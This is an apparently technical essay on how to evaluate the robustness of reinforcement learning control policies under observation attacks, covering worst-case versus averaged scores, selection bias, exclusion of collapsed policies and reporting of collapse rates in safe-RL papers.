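Adding another attack can greatly lower a policy's worst-case reward. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested an undefended PPO policy on Ant, where it had a natural reward of 5,687. Random noise reduced this to 5,261, MAD to 1,759 and Robust Sarsa to 268. A learned adversary reduced it to −872, so using only the first three attacks would have put the policy's worst-case reward slightly above zero.

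For every policy in their tables, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 versions of Robust Sarsa and 100 to 200 learned adversaries, each with different settings, and reported the lowest average reward for each attack. Their results suggest that even the strongest learned adversary can miss the worst case, although they write that it determines an agent's "true robustness". An optimal adversary would lower the reward at least as much as any other attack. In 5 of the paper's 28 combinations of robot and method (own count), however, Robust Sarsa lowered it further than any learned adversary did, by 244 to 539. With 50 episodes per test, chance could explain some of these gaps, but wherever the gap is real, none of the learned adversaries for that policy found the worst case.

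For safety costs, the highest cost found is instead a lower bound on the worst-case cost. Liu and colleagues show that a policy within the cost limit under an ideal MC attack would stay within it under every attack with the same budget. Their ADV-PPOL(MC) policies, trained under the MC attack, had an average cost below the limit of 5 under that attack on all six pairs of robot and task, but they exceeded the limit on five of the six under the MR attack. On Drone-Run, their cost was 3.00 under MC and 13.48 under MR. The MC attack they used must therefore have been weaker than the ideal one (own inference). It follows the gradient of a learned estimate of future cost, and Liu and colleagues believe that the strength of such attacks depends heavily on how good the estimate is.

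The minimum should also include the natural reward, because an attacker can leave the observations unchanged. On Ant, the policy with the SA-PPO penalty had a natural reward of 4,292 but earned 4,662 under MAD and 4,986 under random noise. If Zhang and colleagues had tried only those two attacks, the best-attack column would have shown 4,662, which is higher than the reward without an attack.

### Averaging over policies first or last

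Suppose a method has produced two policies and an experimenter has tried two attacks on each (invented data).

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| Policy B | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 500 | 500 | 100 |

Averaging over policies first and then picking the worst attack gives 500, while picking the worst attack for each policy and then averaging gives 100. The second method can never give a higher result than the first, and the two are equal only when one attack is the worst for every policy.

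The figure of 500 applies to an attacker who must choose one attack before knowing which of the method's policies it will face. The figure of 100 applies to an attacker who can try both attacks on the actual policy and keep the more damaging one. The usual definition of worst-case reward fixes the policy before the attacker chooses, so it corresponds to 100. A paper that claims worst-case robustness should find each policy's worst attack before averaging over policies (own inference).

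Readers often can't make this calculation themselves. Liu and colleagues report only averages over five policies for each attack, so readers can find the worst attack on average but not the worst attack on each policy. On Drone-Run, the highest average cost of plain SA-PPOL is 56.94, under MAD. If some of the five policies were more vulnerable to MC or MR than to MAD, the average of their individual worst costs would be higher, but readers can't tell from the table by how much.

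Learned attacks complicate this because every policy has its own trained attackers. Robust Sarsa, for example, uses a different network against each policy, often with different settings. Suppose a paper takes the strongest of 30 versions for each policy, averages over policies, and then reports the attack type with the lowest average. The paper has picked the version before averaging and the type afterwards, so its result lies between those of the two orders (own inference).

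### What an average over attacks measures

The average over attacks is the score to expect if someone picked an attack at random from the list. It depends on which attacks are on the list, and adding weak ones makes the policy look more robust.

In their appendix, Liu and colleagues give each method's average cost "over all 5 attackers". For the undefended PPOL-vanilla on Car-Run, this average is 64.78, although the policies had a cost of about 184 under the two strongest attacks. The table also lists the individual costs, so readers can recalculate the average.

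| Condition | Cost of PPOL-vanilla on Car-Run |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.16 |
| Random noise | 16.66 |
| MAD | 0.04 |
| AMAD | 3.70 |
| MC | 184.04 |
| MR | 184.08 |
| Average of all six conditions | 64.78 |
| Average of the five attacks | 77.70 |

The published average of 64.78 covers six conditions, including the one without an attack. The average over the five attacks alone is 77.7 (own calculation). The published average reward of 570.6 also matches six conditions rather than five, so the error is probably in the label, not the arithmetic.

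The averaging itself is a bigger problem than this error. Adding five more attacks as weak as MAD would lower the average from 77.7 to 38.9 (own calculation), although the policies would be as vulnerable as before.

An average can also make unsafe methods look safe. The appendix gives 12 average costs for the two ADV-PPOL methods, one for each method on each of the six robot-task pairs. All 12 are below the limit of 5, but in 8 cases at least one attack pushed the method's cost above the limit (own count). For example, ADV-PPOL(MC) on Drone-Run averages 2.75 because four conditions with zero cost offset the 13.48 under MR.

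Policies can also rank differently by average cost than by highest cost. On Drone-Circle, plain SA-PPOL has a lower average cost than PPOL-vanilla (20.62 versus 22.34) but a much higher maximum across attacks (72.83 versus 42.04). PPOL-vanilla's maximum came from MAD, an attack that had almost no effect on Car-Run and doesn't appear in the paper's main table. An experimenter who drops an attack because it failed on one robot may therefore miss the most harmful attack on another.

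The average and worst-case gains also differ widely for Ahmed's two defences. The average gain was 2.4 percentage points, as mentioned earlier, while the result in the worst setting rose from 59.2% to 77.5%. The average covers all 21 settings, so the large gain in the hardest one changed it little (own inference).

An average across attacks is useful when the list of attacks represents conditions the policy will meet. If a sensor has dropouts on 10% of days and noise on 30%, an average with those weights estimates performance over the year. Deliberate attackers don't choose at random, so the minimum is a better summary for them (own inference).

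### Why the lowest of many averages is too low

An experimenter has to estimate a policy's true average reward under each attack from a limited number of episodes. Some estimates come out too low by chance, and choosing the lowest estimate favours those.

Suppose ten attacks are equally strong and episode rewards have a standard deviation of 1,000. With 50 episodes per attack, each average has a standard error of 1,000/√50, or 141. If the ten estimates are independent and normally distributed, the lowest falls on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 218 points, below the true average. This bias grows slowly with the number of attacks and shrinks with the number of episodes (own calculation).

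| Equally strong attacks | Bias with 50 episodes each | Bias with 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 218 | 49 |
| 30 | 289 | 65 |
| 200 | 388 | 87 |
| 2,328 | About 490 | About 110 |

These are the largest values the bias can take for the given spread. If one attack is clearly stronger than the rest, it will have the lowest average almost every time and there will be hardly any bias. Many learned attackers with similar settings can come close to being equally strong. Testing all attacks from the same starting states also reduces the bias, because a hard set of starts then lowers every average.

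Picking the lowest of many noisy averages makes a policy look less robust than it is, whereas trying too few attacks makes it look more robust. The published minimum may even be lower than the true worst case, in which case it isn't the upper bound described earlier.

The bias also lowers the reported reward more for policies whose rewards vary widely. In the 2021 results on HalfCheetah, the policy with the SA-PPO penalty earned 3,028 ± 23 under the strongest attack against it, while a policy with memory, trained against a learned adversary, earned 2,485 ± 1,488. If all the learned adversaries (up to 200) had been equally strong, the bias would be about 580 points for the policy with memory and about 9 for the other, enough to explain the whole gap of 543 (own calculation). This is an extreme case, since the adversaries were surely not all equally strong, but the published numbers are compatible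 with a substantial bias.

Part of the difference between the two orders of averaging comes from the same source. When ten attacks are equally strong against each of five policies, again with 50 episodes per test, the minimum of the averages uses 250 episodes per attack and is about 97 points too low. The average of the five minima is 218 points too low. The two summaries differ by about 120 points, although no policy is particularly weak to any one attack (own calculation).

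The remedy is to choose the attack on one set of episodes and measure it on another. After finding the attack with the lowest average reward, the experimenter runs it again on fresh episodes and reports only the new result. This removes the bias, because luck in the first set does not affect the second. The chosen attack may not be the strongest on the list, but its new average is still a fair estimate of an upper bound on the worst-case reward. The re-run adds very little work, because it involves only one attack, which already exists. Zhang and colleagues (2021) report the lowest reward from the search itself and do not describe a re-run.

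### Searching a large population of attackers

Andam and colleagues searched much more widely in 2026, attacking each agent with 2,328 learned attackers: 432 versions of Robust Sarsa, 600 learned adversaries of the 2021 kind, and 1,296 versions of PA-AD. In PA-AD, a trained network picks a harmful action, and the attack then uses gradients to search for a false observation that makes the policy take it.

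One study tested whether an attacker tuned against one defence also works well against another. It trained policies with six defences, attacked each with the same 432 PA-AD settings, and listed the strongest 5% of settings for each defence. The lists overlapped very little. A new defence may therefore look robust only because the attacker's settings were tuned on an undefended policy.

No single type of attack was enough either. Robust Sarsa was the strongest of the three types in 10 of 18 combinations of robot and defence, the learned adversary in seven, and PA-AD in one (own count). The clearest case is a Walker2d policy trained against PA-AD. Its lowest reward was 1,624 under Robust Sarsa, but 3,737 under PA-AD and 4,701 under the learned adversaries. Almost 1,900 attackers of the other two types did not expose this serious weakness, and without Robust Sarsa the policy would have scored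 far above every other defence on that robot.

Andam and colleagues summarise these results with the minimum reward over attackers and with the CVaR, the average reward under the most harmful few percent of attackers. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the highest mean and median over attackers failed catastrophically under some of them. The percentage used for the CVaR can also change the ranking. On Walker2d, their method, Advis, did better than the SA-PPO penalty when they averaged over the most harmful 2% of attackers or fewer, and worse when they included more.

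CVaR over attackers is less sensitive to one lucky result than a minimum is, but it depends on the search grid. Adding a thousand useless settings to the grid would put more attackers in the worst 1% and so raise their average, even though the policy hasn't changed. CVaR values are therefore comparable only between policies that faced the same grid (own inference).

Testing all six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot, or roughly 36 minutes per attacker (own calculation). Andam and colleagues tested whether a smaller search would be enough by attacking policies with 7, 14, 28 or 56 randomly drawn Robust Sarsa settings. None of the random searches found a stronger attack than the full grid, though the larger ones came closer. This is roughly what would be expected by chance. If 5% of settings are very effective, 14 random draws include at least one of them 51% of the time, and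 56 draws do 94% of the time. If only 1% are effective, 56 draws include one 43% of the time (own calculation).

The wide search leaves one selection effect in place, because Andam and colleagues tested candidate settings for each defence against the attackers and kept those with the best result under the full set. The published score is therefore the highest of several minima, which tends to make it too high for those attackers. Training new attackers after choosing the defence would remove this effect (own inference).

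### What to state about the attacks

A paper should give the size of the attack budget, its units, the distance measure, and any other restriction on the attacker. Ahmed's agents see a grid of zeros and ones, and attacked values must stay between zero and one. An attacker with a budget of 0.20 can therefore lower a one to 0.8 but can't raise it to 1.2, so it is weaker than an attacker with the same budget and no such restriction.

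Results at several attack budgets are more informative than results at one. Under the Robust Sarsa attack on Hopper, Advis beat the SA-PPO penalty by 640 points at a budget of 0.05, by 250 at 0.075 and by only 37 at 0.1. Using several budgets also helps check the attack. A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so the worst-case reward can't rise as the budget grows. If the measured reward rises by more than chance would explain, the search at the larger budget was too weak (own inference).

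Readers need to know how many attackers were tried, which settings were searched, and whether the search was repeated for each policy. Trying the same number of attackers on every policy doesn't guarantee equal tuning effort. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues searched attacker learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times a reference value. The reference was the adversary's learning rate for policies that had trained against a learned adversary, and the policy's learning rate for the others. The two groups therefore faced attackers tuned over different ranges.

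A plot of the lowest reward against the number of attackers tried would show whether the reward had levelled off. If the curve is still falling at the last attacker, the bound is probably loose (own inference).

**Attacker seeds and restarts.** Papers should count the training seeds of learned attackers separately from those of the policies. Andam and colleagues use "seeds" for the three training runs of each defence, the three runs of each PA-AD setting, and the 20 sets of test episodes. The average over attacker seeds shows how strong a typical attempt is, while the minimum shows how strong an attacker is who can try several times. A paper making a worst-case claim should use the minimum and then do a re-run on fresh episodes.

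Attacks that need no training can also involve chance. Projected gradient descent, one of Ahmed's attacks, starts from a random false observation within the budget and improves it in small steps. A poor start can lead to a poor attack, so experimenters often restart the search several times for each observation and keep the most harmful result. If one start succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five independent starts succeeds 83% of the time (own calculation). Ahmed's standard version uses a single start.

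Restarts of this kind avoid the selection bias described above if the attack compares them by a quantity it can calculate exactly, such as the change in the policy's action probabilities. Repeating a whole evaluation five times and reporting the lowest average reward introduces that bias, because each average depends on which episodes happened to go badly.

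## Whether to leave out policies that fail without any attack

On Ant-Circle, where a four-legged robot earns reward for following a circle, two of the seven methods that Liu and colleagues compared produced policies that earn almost no reward even without any attack: 0.65 and 0.63, compared with 186.71 for the undefended PPOL-vanilla. The cost of both policies is zero under every attack.

| Method on Ant-Circle | Natural reward | Natural cost | Cost under MC | Cost under MR |
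|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOL-vanilla | 186.71 | 4.47 | 67.43 | 80.59 |
| PPOL-random | 140.10 | 3.58 | 35.69 | 54.54 |
| SA-PPOL | 197.90 | 3.40 | 76.45 | 82.24 |
| SA-PPOL(MC) | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-PPOL(MR) | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 121.57 | 1.24 | 1.90 | 9.00 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 123.13 | 0.46 | 5.72 | 3.00 |

The two collapsed methods rank best by cost, since a robot that stands still incurs no cost on these tasks. It also receives almost no reward, because most of the reward depends on how fast it moves around the centre.

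A ranking that puts motionless robots first is of little use to anyone who wants the task done. But leaving out their policies also leaves out a result, because the same training procedure produced these failures and the other policies in the table.

### The 30% rule

Liu and colleagues highlight the two methods with the lowest cost under each attack and break ties by reward. They don't highlight a method if its natural reward is below 30% of PPOL-vanilla's on the same task. They mark these entries with a star but still print their numbers, so a reader who disagrees with the rule can ignore it.

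Four entries get a star under the rule: SA-PPOL(MR) on Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Ant-Circle, and SA-PPOL(MC) on Ant-Circle. The main table highlights 36 places, two for each attack, with three attacks on each of six robot-task pairs. Without the rule, collapsed methods would take eight places, six on Ant-Circle and two on Drone-Run. With the rule, all eight go to Liu and colleagues' own two ADV-PPOL methods (our count).

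That doesn't make the rule unfair, since almost any sensible rule would exclude a robot that earns 0.3% of the normal reward. But the highlighting on Ant-Circle makes the winners look better than they are. Each ADV-PPOL method exceeds the cost limit of 5 under one of the two strongest attacks. The only methods that stay within the limit under both attacks don't perform the task, so no method solved Ant-Circle.

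A collapsed policy isn't always safe. The starred entry for SA-PPOL(MR) on Ant-Run has a natural reward of 114, about 16% of PPOL-vanilla's, and a natural cost of 6.63, which exceeds the cost limit even without an attack.

### Why these methods failed

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to a conflict between the attack and the penalty used in training. The SA-PPOL penalty uses the action on the true observation as the correct one and pulls the action on the false observation towards it.

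This usually works with the MAD attack. But the MR attack searches for false observations that lead the policy to more rewarding actions. The penalty then pulls those actions back towards less rewarding ones, which makes the policy less likely to explore states with high reward. The MC attack can have a similar effect, because unsafe behaviour often earns more reward in these tasks.

The pattern of stars fits this explanation, since three of the four belong to the MR version. The explanation doesn't account for why both versions learned well on the car tasks, although Liu and colleagues describe those tasks as simpler and easier to train. They don't report an experiment that isolates the cause. ADV-PPOL also raises the attack budget gradually during training, because a strong attacker at the start may keep the agent from exploring. The pseudocode for SA-PPOL has no such step, so the gradual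 increase could explain part of the difference in collapse (own inference).

If the explanation is right, these collapses result from how the method behaves on these tasks, not from unlucky seeds. Liu and colleagues cite them in their text as evidence that their own methods train more stably.

### How much the choice of 30% matters

A reader can test the rule by moving the line and counting which entries fall below it (own calculation).

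| Line, as a share of PPOL-vanilla's natural reward | Entries barred | Of these, ADV-PPOL entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 |
| 17% to 43% | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 6 | 1 |
| 60% | 8 | 2 |
| 70% | 15 | 7 |

The same four entries get a star at any cutoff from 17% to 43%, so choosing exactly 30% made no difference here. This is reassuring because readers can't tell from a published cutoff alone whether the researchers chose it before or after they saw the results.

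A threshold of 50% of PPOL-vanilla's reward would change which results are highlighted on Drone-Circle. It would exclude ADV-PPOL(MC), which earns 44%, and SA-PPOL(MR), which earns 48%, but keep ADV-PPOL(MR), which earns 50.7%. ADV-PPOL(MC) would lose its highlights under the MC and MR attacks, one to PPOL-random, with a cost of 12.9, and the other to PPOL-vanilla, with a cost of 20.0.

The ADV-PPOL methods are sensitive to a high cutoff on natural reward because they give up some of that reward to stay further from the safety boundary. A drone that earns 44% of the usual reward may just be cautious. In the middle of the range, natural reward alone can't distinguish caution from failure, and any cutoff there is partly a judgement about how much performance to give up for safety.

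A cutoff can also be so close to a policy's reward that the data can't settle whether the policy passes. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, plain DDPG had a natural reward of 3,302 ± 762 on Hopper, and a version that trained under attack on every step earned 973. A cutoff at 30% of plain DDPG's reward would be 991 and would exclude the attack-trained version by 18 points. But the cutoff itself is uncertain by about 32 points in either direction, based on the standard error of plain DDPG's reward over 50 episodes (own calculation).

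### When a percentage is the wrong measure

A cutoff set as a percentage of reward makes sense only if zero reward means that the policy did nothing useful, which isn't true in some tasks. In Reacher, another task in the 2020 paper, rewards are negative and plain DDPG earned −4.37. A cutoff at 30 per cent of that would be −1.31, so plain DDPG itself would fall below it.

Bonuses cause the opposite problem. Suppose Ant-Circle added 1 point for every step in which the robot stays upright. Over 300 steps, a motionless ant would earn about 300.6 and a PPOL-vanilla ant that never falls would earn about 486.7. The motionless ant would get 62% of the PPOL-vanilla ant's reward and pass easily (own calculation).

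Measuring progress above a policy that does nothing avoids both problems:

share of the task done = (natural reward − idle reward) / (reference reward − idle reward).

Including the bonus in the idle reward brings the motionless ant back to about 0%. This is the same idea as rescaling Atari scores so that random play counts as zero. The result still depends on which agent supplies the reference reward, and this choice matters even more when only one of the agents has a safety limit.

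### Averages let partial collapse through

Liu and colleagues apply their reward cutoff to a method's average over five policies. In each of the four starred entries, the printed spread is so small that all five policies must be below the cutoff. For example, SA-PPOL(MR) on Ant-Run has a reward of 114 ± 36, so no single policy could average more than 186, and the cutoff is 211 (own calculation).

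A method that collapses on only some seeds can pass. If three of its five policies collapse and get zero reward while the other two match PPOL-vanilla, its average reward is 40% of PPOL-vanilla's, which is above the threshold.

SA-PPOL(MC) on Ant-Run probably did something like this. Its natural reward is 383 ± 257, or 55% of PPOL-vanilla's, so it has no star. The table below shows how five policies could produce that mean and standard deviation if they fall into two groups and each policy's reward varies little between episodes (own calculation).

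| Policies in the low group | Reward of the low group | Reward of the high group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −130 | 512 |
| 2 of 5 | 69 | 593 |
| 3 of 5 | 174 | 697 |
| 4 of 5 | 255 | 896 |

The middle rows are much more plausible than the first, which requires a policy that loses reward, or the last, which requires one that beats PPOL-vanilla's 703 by nearly 200 points. Five evenly spaced rewards would also put two policies below the line of 211. So two or three of the five policies probably collapsed.

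The costs suggest that three of the five policies fail. Under the MC attack, this method has a cost of 34.3 ± 42.2, as would result from three policies with a cost of about zero and two with a cost of about 86. Under the MR attack, the same split gives costs of about zero and 96 (own calculation). The natural explanation is that the policies with no cost are the ones with little reward, but the printed averages can't confirm this. If so, the average of 34.3 makes the method look much safer than its working policies are.

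The same check is inconclusive for one ADV-PPOL entry. ADV-PPOL(MR) has a natural reward of 226 ± 74 on Drone-Run. One policy at 78 and four at 263 would give these figures, and 263 is also what ADV-PPOL(MC) earns on that task. The policy at 78 would be below the line of 104. Two policies at about 135 and three higher ones would also fit, and then none would be below the line (own calculation). Listing the five policies' rewards in an appendix would show whether any of them is.

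Applying a cutoff to each policy avoids these guesses. It also lets a paper report how often a method collapses, instead of classifying the whole method as collapsed or not.

### Keeping the failures in the table

Zhang and colleagues (2020), by contrast, kept collapsed agents in their results table, without stars or separate treatment. They compared their defence with PPO agents trained under attack on half or all of their steps. All six of these agents, two on each of three robots, earned less than 6% of the undefended agent's natural reward (own calculation). On Hopper, the agent trained entirely under attack had a natural reward of 6.1 and a reward of 3.6 under the strongest attack.

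These policies' failure is one of the paper's findings. Earlier work had trained agents under attack to try to make them robust, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that doing so naively "deteriorates performance" and doesn't reliably help against attacks. Excluding these rows would have removed the evidence for that conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues could leave the rows in because they rank agents by their reward under attack. A policy that earns 6.1 without an attack can't earn much under one, so it ranks last. But such a policy could rank well in a safety ranking by cost, or in a ranking by how much the reward falls, as the Walker2d results described earlier show.

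A 30% cutoff on natural reward can exclude an agent that does comparatively well under attack. The 2020 paper also lists results for an agent trained by imitation learning on the Atari game BankHeist. The agent's natural reward was 239, only 18% of the 1,308 that an undefended agent earned. Under attack, it earned 191, while the undefended agent earned 56. The comparison is loose, because the imitation agent faced an attack with four optimisation steps and the undefended agent faced one with ten. Still, a user who expects attacks might prefer the imitation agent, which a filter on natural reward would have excluded.

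There is little reason to exclude policies that fail without an attack when robustness is measured by reward. They are a problem mainly when it is measured by cost, because a policy can then get a perfect score by not attempting the task.

### Selecting on an outcome of training

Medical trials face a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug. Suppose a drug has no benefit, but its side effects cause the sickest fifth of patients to quit. The patients who continue are then healthier on average than the placebo group, so the drug appears to work. Trial statisticians guard against this with intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all patients in the group they were assigned to, including those who quit.

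In a clinical trial, random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but removing people afterwards for a reason that the treatment influences means the groups are no longer comparable. Training seeds have the same role as random assignment in a robustness experiment, and the training method influences whether a policy collapses. Leaving out the collapsed policies therefore compares all of one method's runs with a favourable selection of the other's. A trimmed average such as the interquartile mean (IQM) can also drop the failed runs without readers noticing.

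Robust training probably causes collapse. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* argues that if the attacks used in training are too strong, the agent may be unable to solve the task and so lose the feedback it needs to improve. The paper illustrates excessive caution with a small grid that has one rewarded goal and several cells that end the episode with a penalty. When the attacker can change where the agent's moves lead, a standard robust planning method becomes so cautious that it avoids the path to the goal, a failure similar to that of the motionless ant.

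The paper's remedy is to limit the attacker during training so that part of the reward stays within reach. For every state and action, the best achievable return must be at least

worst-case return + α × (normal return − worst-case return),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. In tests on HalfCheetah, agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 kept performing well across a wide range of attack strengths. If a design choice in the training attack can decide whether an agent still learns, then collapse is part of what an experiment should measure.

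Patterson and colleagues compare dropping failed runs to a practice in animal research, where scientists commonly exclude animals that perform poorly after several retries. Scientists can justify this because geneticists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, and an animal with such a gene would have done badly whatever the experimenter did. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge of why a run failed, so Patterson and colleagues advise caution in dropping outliers.

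Leaving out failing policies is much safer before the methods being compared start to differ. *Reward-Preserving Attacks* starts from a pre-trained agent that already runs well and fine-tunes it in different ways. Choosing a working agent at that point favours none of the fine-tuning methods, just as a trial can restrict entry to patients who meet certain criteria. This choice does limit the conclusion to agents that already work (own inference).

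Including every run in the analysis, as medical trials include every patient, helps only if failures score badly on the measured outcome. A drug trial that included every patient but recorded zero pain for those who died would favour a lethal drug. Recording zero cost for a robot that doesn't move has the same flaw, so averaging cost over all runs isn't enough.

### Counting policies that do the task within the limit

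In an invented example, methods A and B each produce ten policies, and the cost limit is 5. Four of A's policies collapse and have zero cost, while the other six perform the task at a cost of 2 under attack. All ten of B's policies perform the task, each at a cost of 4.

| Summary | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of the working policies | 2.0 | 4.0 | A |
| Mean cost of all policies | 1.2 | 4.0 | A |
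| Policies that perform the task within the limit | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | B |

Excluding the collapsed policies favours A, and including them favours A even more, because their zeros pull its mean down from 2.0 to 1.2. Neither choice counts the collapses against A. The last row does. It gives the joint success rate:

joint success rate = (policies with natural reward ≥ the task line and attack cost ≤ the cost limit) / (all training runs).

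The attack cost here should be the policy's highest average cost under any of the attacks. The denominator is the number of all runs the experimenters started, so a collapsed policy lowers the rate as much as an unsafe one does.

The joint success rate also doesn't depend on how much cost the task assigns to a failure. If A's collapsed policies each had a cost of 6.63, as on Ant-Run, A's mean cost over all runs would rise from 1.2 to 3.9, but its joint success rate would still be 6 of 10 (own calculation).

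Averages don't show how many runs succeeded. B's mean cost of 4 could also come from six policies with a cost of 2 and four with a cost of 7. B would then succeed in six of ten runs, the same as A, and its working policies would be as good as A's. The methods would differ only in that A's failed policies stand still while B's exceed the limit, yet A's mean cost over the remaining policies would be half of B's.

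Liu and colleagues don't publish scores for each policy, but their averages allow a rough version that counts robot-task pairs instead of policies. The first column of numbers below counts the pairs on which a method's average cost stayed within the limit under all five attacks. The second counts only those on which the method also passed the 30% line (own count).

| Method | Within the cost limit | Within the limit and above the 30% line |
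|---|---|---|
| PPOL-vanilla, PPOL-random and SA-PPOL | 0 of 6 each | 0 of 6 each |
| SA-PPOL(MC) | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| SA-PPOL(MR) | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

SA-PPOL(MR) looks better than ADV-PPOL(MC) on cost alone, but both of its successes are collapsed policies. The second column supports Liu and colleagues' preference for ADV-PPOL(MR), but that method met both conditions on only half the pairs. The counts in that column are the same for any task line from 1% to 61%. Moving the line affects them less than it affects the highlighting, because most entries in the disputed middle range also exceed the cost limit.

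Researchers must also decide whether a policy has to keep performing the task under attack. SA-PPOL(MC) on Drone-Run has a natural reward of 223, or 64% of PPOL-vanilla's, so it passes the line for natural reward. Under the MAD attack, its reward drops to 65 and its cost is zero. The attack seems to have kept the drone out of danger by stopping it from doing its job. This is a good result if stopping is an acceptable response to bad sensor readings, as it might be for a warehouse robot. If the robot has to finish its job, the joint success rate should also include a line for reward under attack (own inference).

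### When the survivors are the right group

The average over working policies is useful to a developer who trains several policies, because the developer can measure natural reward before deployment and discard the collapsed ones with almost no effort. This developer cares about how safe the remaining policies are, and by that measure A is better than B.

A requires extra training. If 40% of runs collapse, getting one working policy takes 1.7 runs on average, and four runs give a 97% chance of at least one (own calculation). The extra time is trivial on Car-Run, where a run takes about four hours, but on Ant-Circle, where a run takes up to a week, four runs could take a month of computing.

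So a paper can report the average over the policies that didn't collapse, as long as it gives the collapse rate alongside. The average misleads readers who take it for the expected result of a single training run. Someone who can train A only once has a 40% chance of getting nothing usable.

The joint success rate also has two weaknesses. First, it treats a cost of 5.1 like the far more dangerous cost of 184, and a cost of 4.9 like a cost of zero. Printing each policy's reward and cost next to the rate shows these differences. Second, the rate is imprecise with few runs, and only more seeds can fix that. Even the difference between 6 of 10 and 10 of 10 isn't significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09 in Fisher's exact test, own calculation).

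### Fixing the line in advance

A team that sees the results before choosing a threshold can nearly always justify one that favors its method. In the table above, thresholds of 30% and 50% both sound reasonable, but only one of them excludes an ADV-PPOL entry. Recording the threshold and the number of seeds before the main experiment removes the temptation to choose this way. A dated file in the project's code repository is enough.

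The threshold for counting a policy as collapsed is best based on what the task requires, such as completing one lap or staying upright to the end. If the task sets no such standard, a pilot study can show where working and collapsed policies separate. Most collapsed policies in these experiments earn almost no reward, so a threshold in the gap between the two groups will rarely be controversial. If the team also used the pilot's policies to tune the method, those policies shouldn't count towards the published collapse rate. Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing a method's settings on one set of seeds and evaluating them on new ones. The same split gives a fair estimate of how often the method collapses (own inference).

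If some policies are close to the cutoff for being left out, the paper should include a short table like the one above, showing how the results change with a different cutoff. Testing those policies on more episodes also helps, because chance can put a policy on the wrong side of the cutoff.

### Reporting how often training collapses

"Five policies per method" can mean five runs or the first five runs that worked. If a method collapses in 40% of runs and the team replaces each failed run with a new seed, getting five working policies takes 8.3 runs on average (own calculation), but the published table will show five good policies and no collapses. Replacing failed seeds is therefore an exclusion rule, and a paper that does it should say how many runs it started so that readers can calculate the collapse rate.

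Testing only a few seeds gives an imprecise estimate of how often a method collapses. If all five policies collapse, as in Liu and colleagues' starred entries, one can be 95% confident that the method collapses on at least 55% of seeds for that task. If three of five collapse, as they may have for SA-PPOL(MC) on Ant-Run, the 95% interval runs from 15% to 95% (own calculation), which is enough to show that the method is unreliable but too wide to show how unreliable it is.

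A team that finds the cause of a collapse and fixes it has a new method, and should run every seed again, including those that worked before. Repeating only the failed seeds biases the comparison in the method's favour, because only bad results are replaced. It also misses any good runs that the fix may have made worse.

### Crashed and unfinished runs

Some runs crash before producing a policy. How to handle them depends on whether the method could have caused the crash. A power cut or a full disk is unrelated to the method, so the team can repeat the run with the same seed and report the new result. A run that stops because the network's weights have grown without bound is a training failure and should count in the denominator of the joint success rate.

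Patterson and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment in which a researcher adds a momentum term to a learning rule to find out whether the rule still diverges on a problem known to cause divergence. The rule diverges on seed after seed. If the researcher deleted these runs as crashes, no data would be left, although the runs had answered the question.

If the software is fully deterministic, repeating the run with the same seed can help show what caused a crash. A crash that happens again at the same step comes from the training itself or from a bug, while one that disappears probably came from the machine (own inference).

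Time limits on shared computers can unintentionally remove failing runs. When training lasts for a fixed number of episodes, poor agents can take far longer than good ones, because an agent that never reaches its goal has very long episodes. The time limit then cuts off mostly bad runs. Patterson and colleagues prefer training for a fixed number of steps, partly because it makes running times predictable. This also keeps slow failures in the data.

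If the cause of a crash remains unknown, the paper can report the result twice, counting the crashed run first as a failure and then as a success. Suppose two of ten runs crashed and seven of the other eight policies performed the task within the limit. The joint success rate would be 70% in the first case and 90% in the second. Dropping the two runs would give 88%, close to the higher figure (own calculation).

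## Comparing safe agents with unconstrained ones

Even before an attack, a safe agent usually earns less reward than an unconstrained one, and the unconstrained agent may already exceed the cost limit. Which agent looks more robust therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter measures the effect of an attack.

### Two starting points

A cost limit restricts which policies an agent may use, so the best reward within the limit can't be higher than the best reward overall. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more than the best policy within the limit. They study only tasks that have tempting policies, because without them an agent can ignore the limit and maximise reward.

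The paper reports no results for unconstrained agents, but its attack results give a lower bound on the reward such an agent could earn. A policy under attack still maps each true state to an action, so an unconstrained agent could in principle behave the same way. On Ant-Circle, SA-PPOL earned 246.8 under the MR attack, while the highest reward any method earned without an attack was 197.9. An agent that ignores the safety limit could therefore earn at least about 25% more than the best of these safe agents. On Car-Run, the same comparison gives at least 11% (own calculation).

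Safe and unconstrained agents also differ in their cost without an attack, and an unconstrained agent's cost can already be so high that an attacker can raise it only a little. On Car-Run, where episodes last 200 steps, the undefended safe agent has a cost of 184 under attack. This is probably close to the maximum from speeding alone, since the car needs some time to accelerate. An unconstrained car would probably speed even without an attack and have a similar cost (own inference).

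In theory, any increase in cost would also push the best safe policy over the limit. Liu and colleagues prove that its expected cost equals the limit exactly, provided that policies may switch between behaviours. If its cost were lower, the agent could follow a tempting policy in a small share of episodes and gain reward while keeping its average cost within the limit. Trained agents can be much further below the limit. On Car-Run, for example, the undefended agent had a natural cost of only 0.16.

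### Level, change and share

*R*₀ and *C*₀ are a policy's natural reward and cost, *R*₁ and *C*₁ are its reward and cost under attack, and κ is the cost limit. Researchers use four measures.

| Measure | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Level under attack | *R*₁ | *C*₁ |
| Change | *R*₁ − *R*₀ | *C*₁ − *C*₀ |
| Share kept | *R*₁ / *R*₀ | Undefined when *C*₀ is zero |
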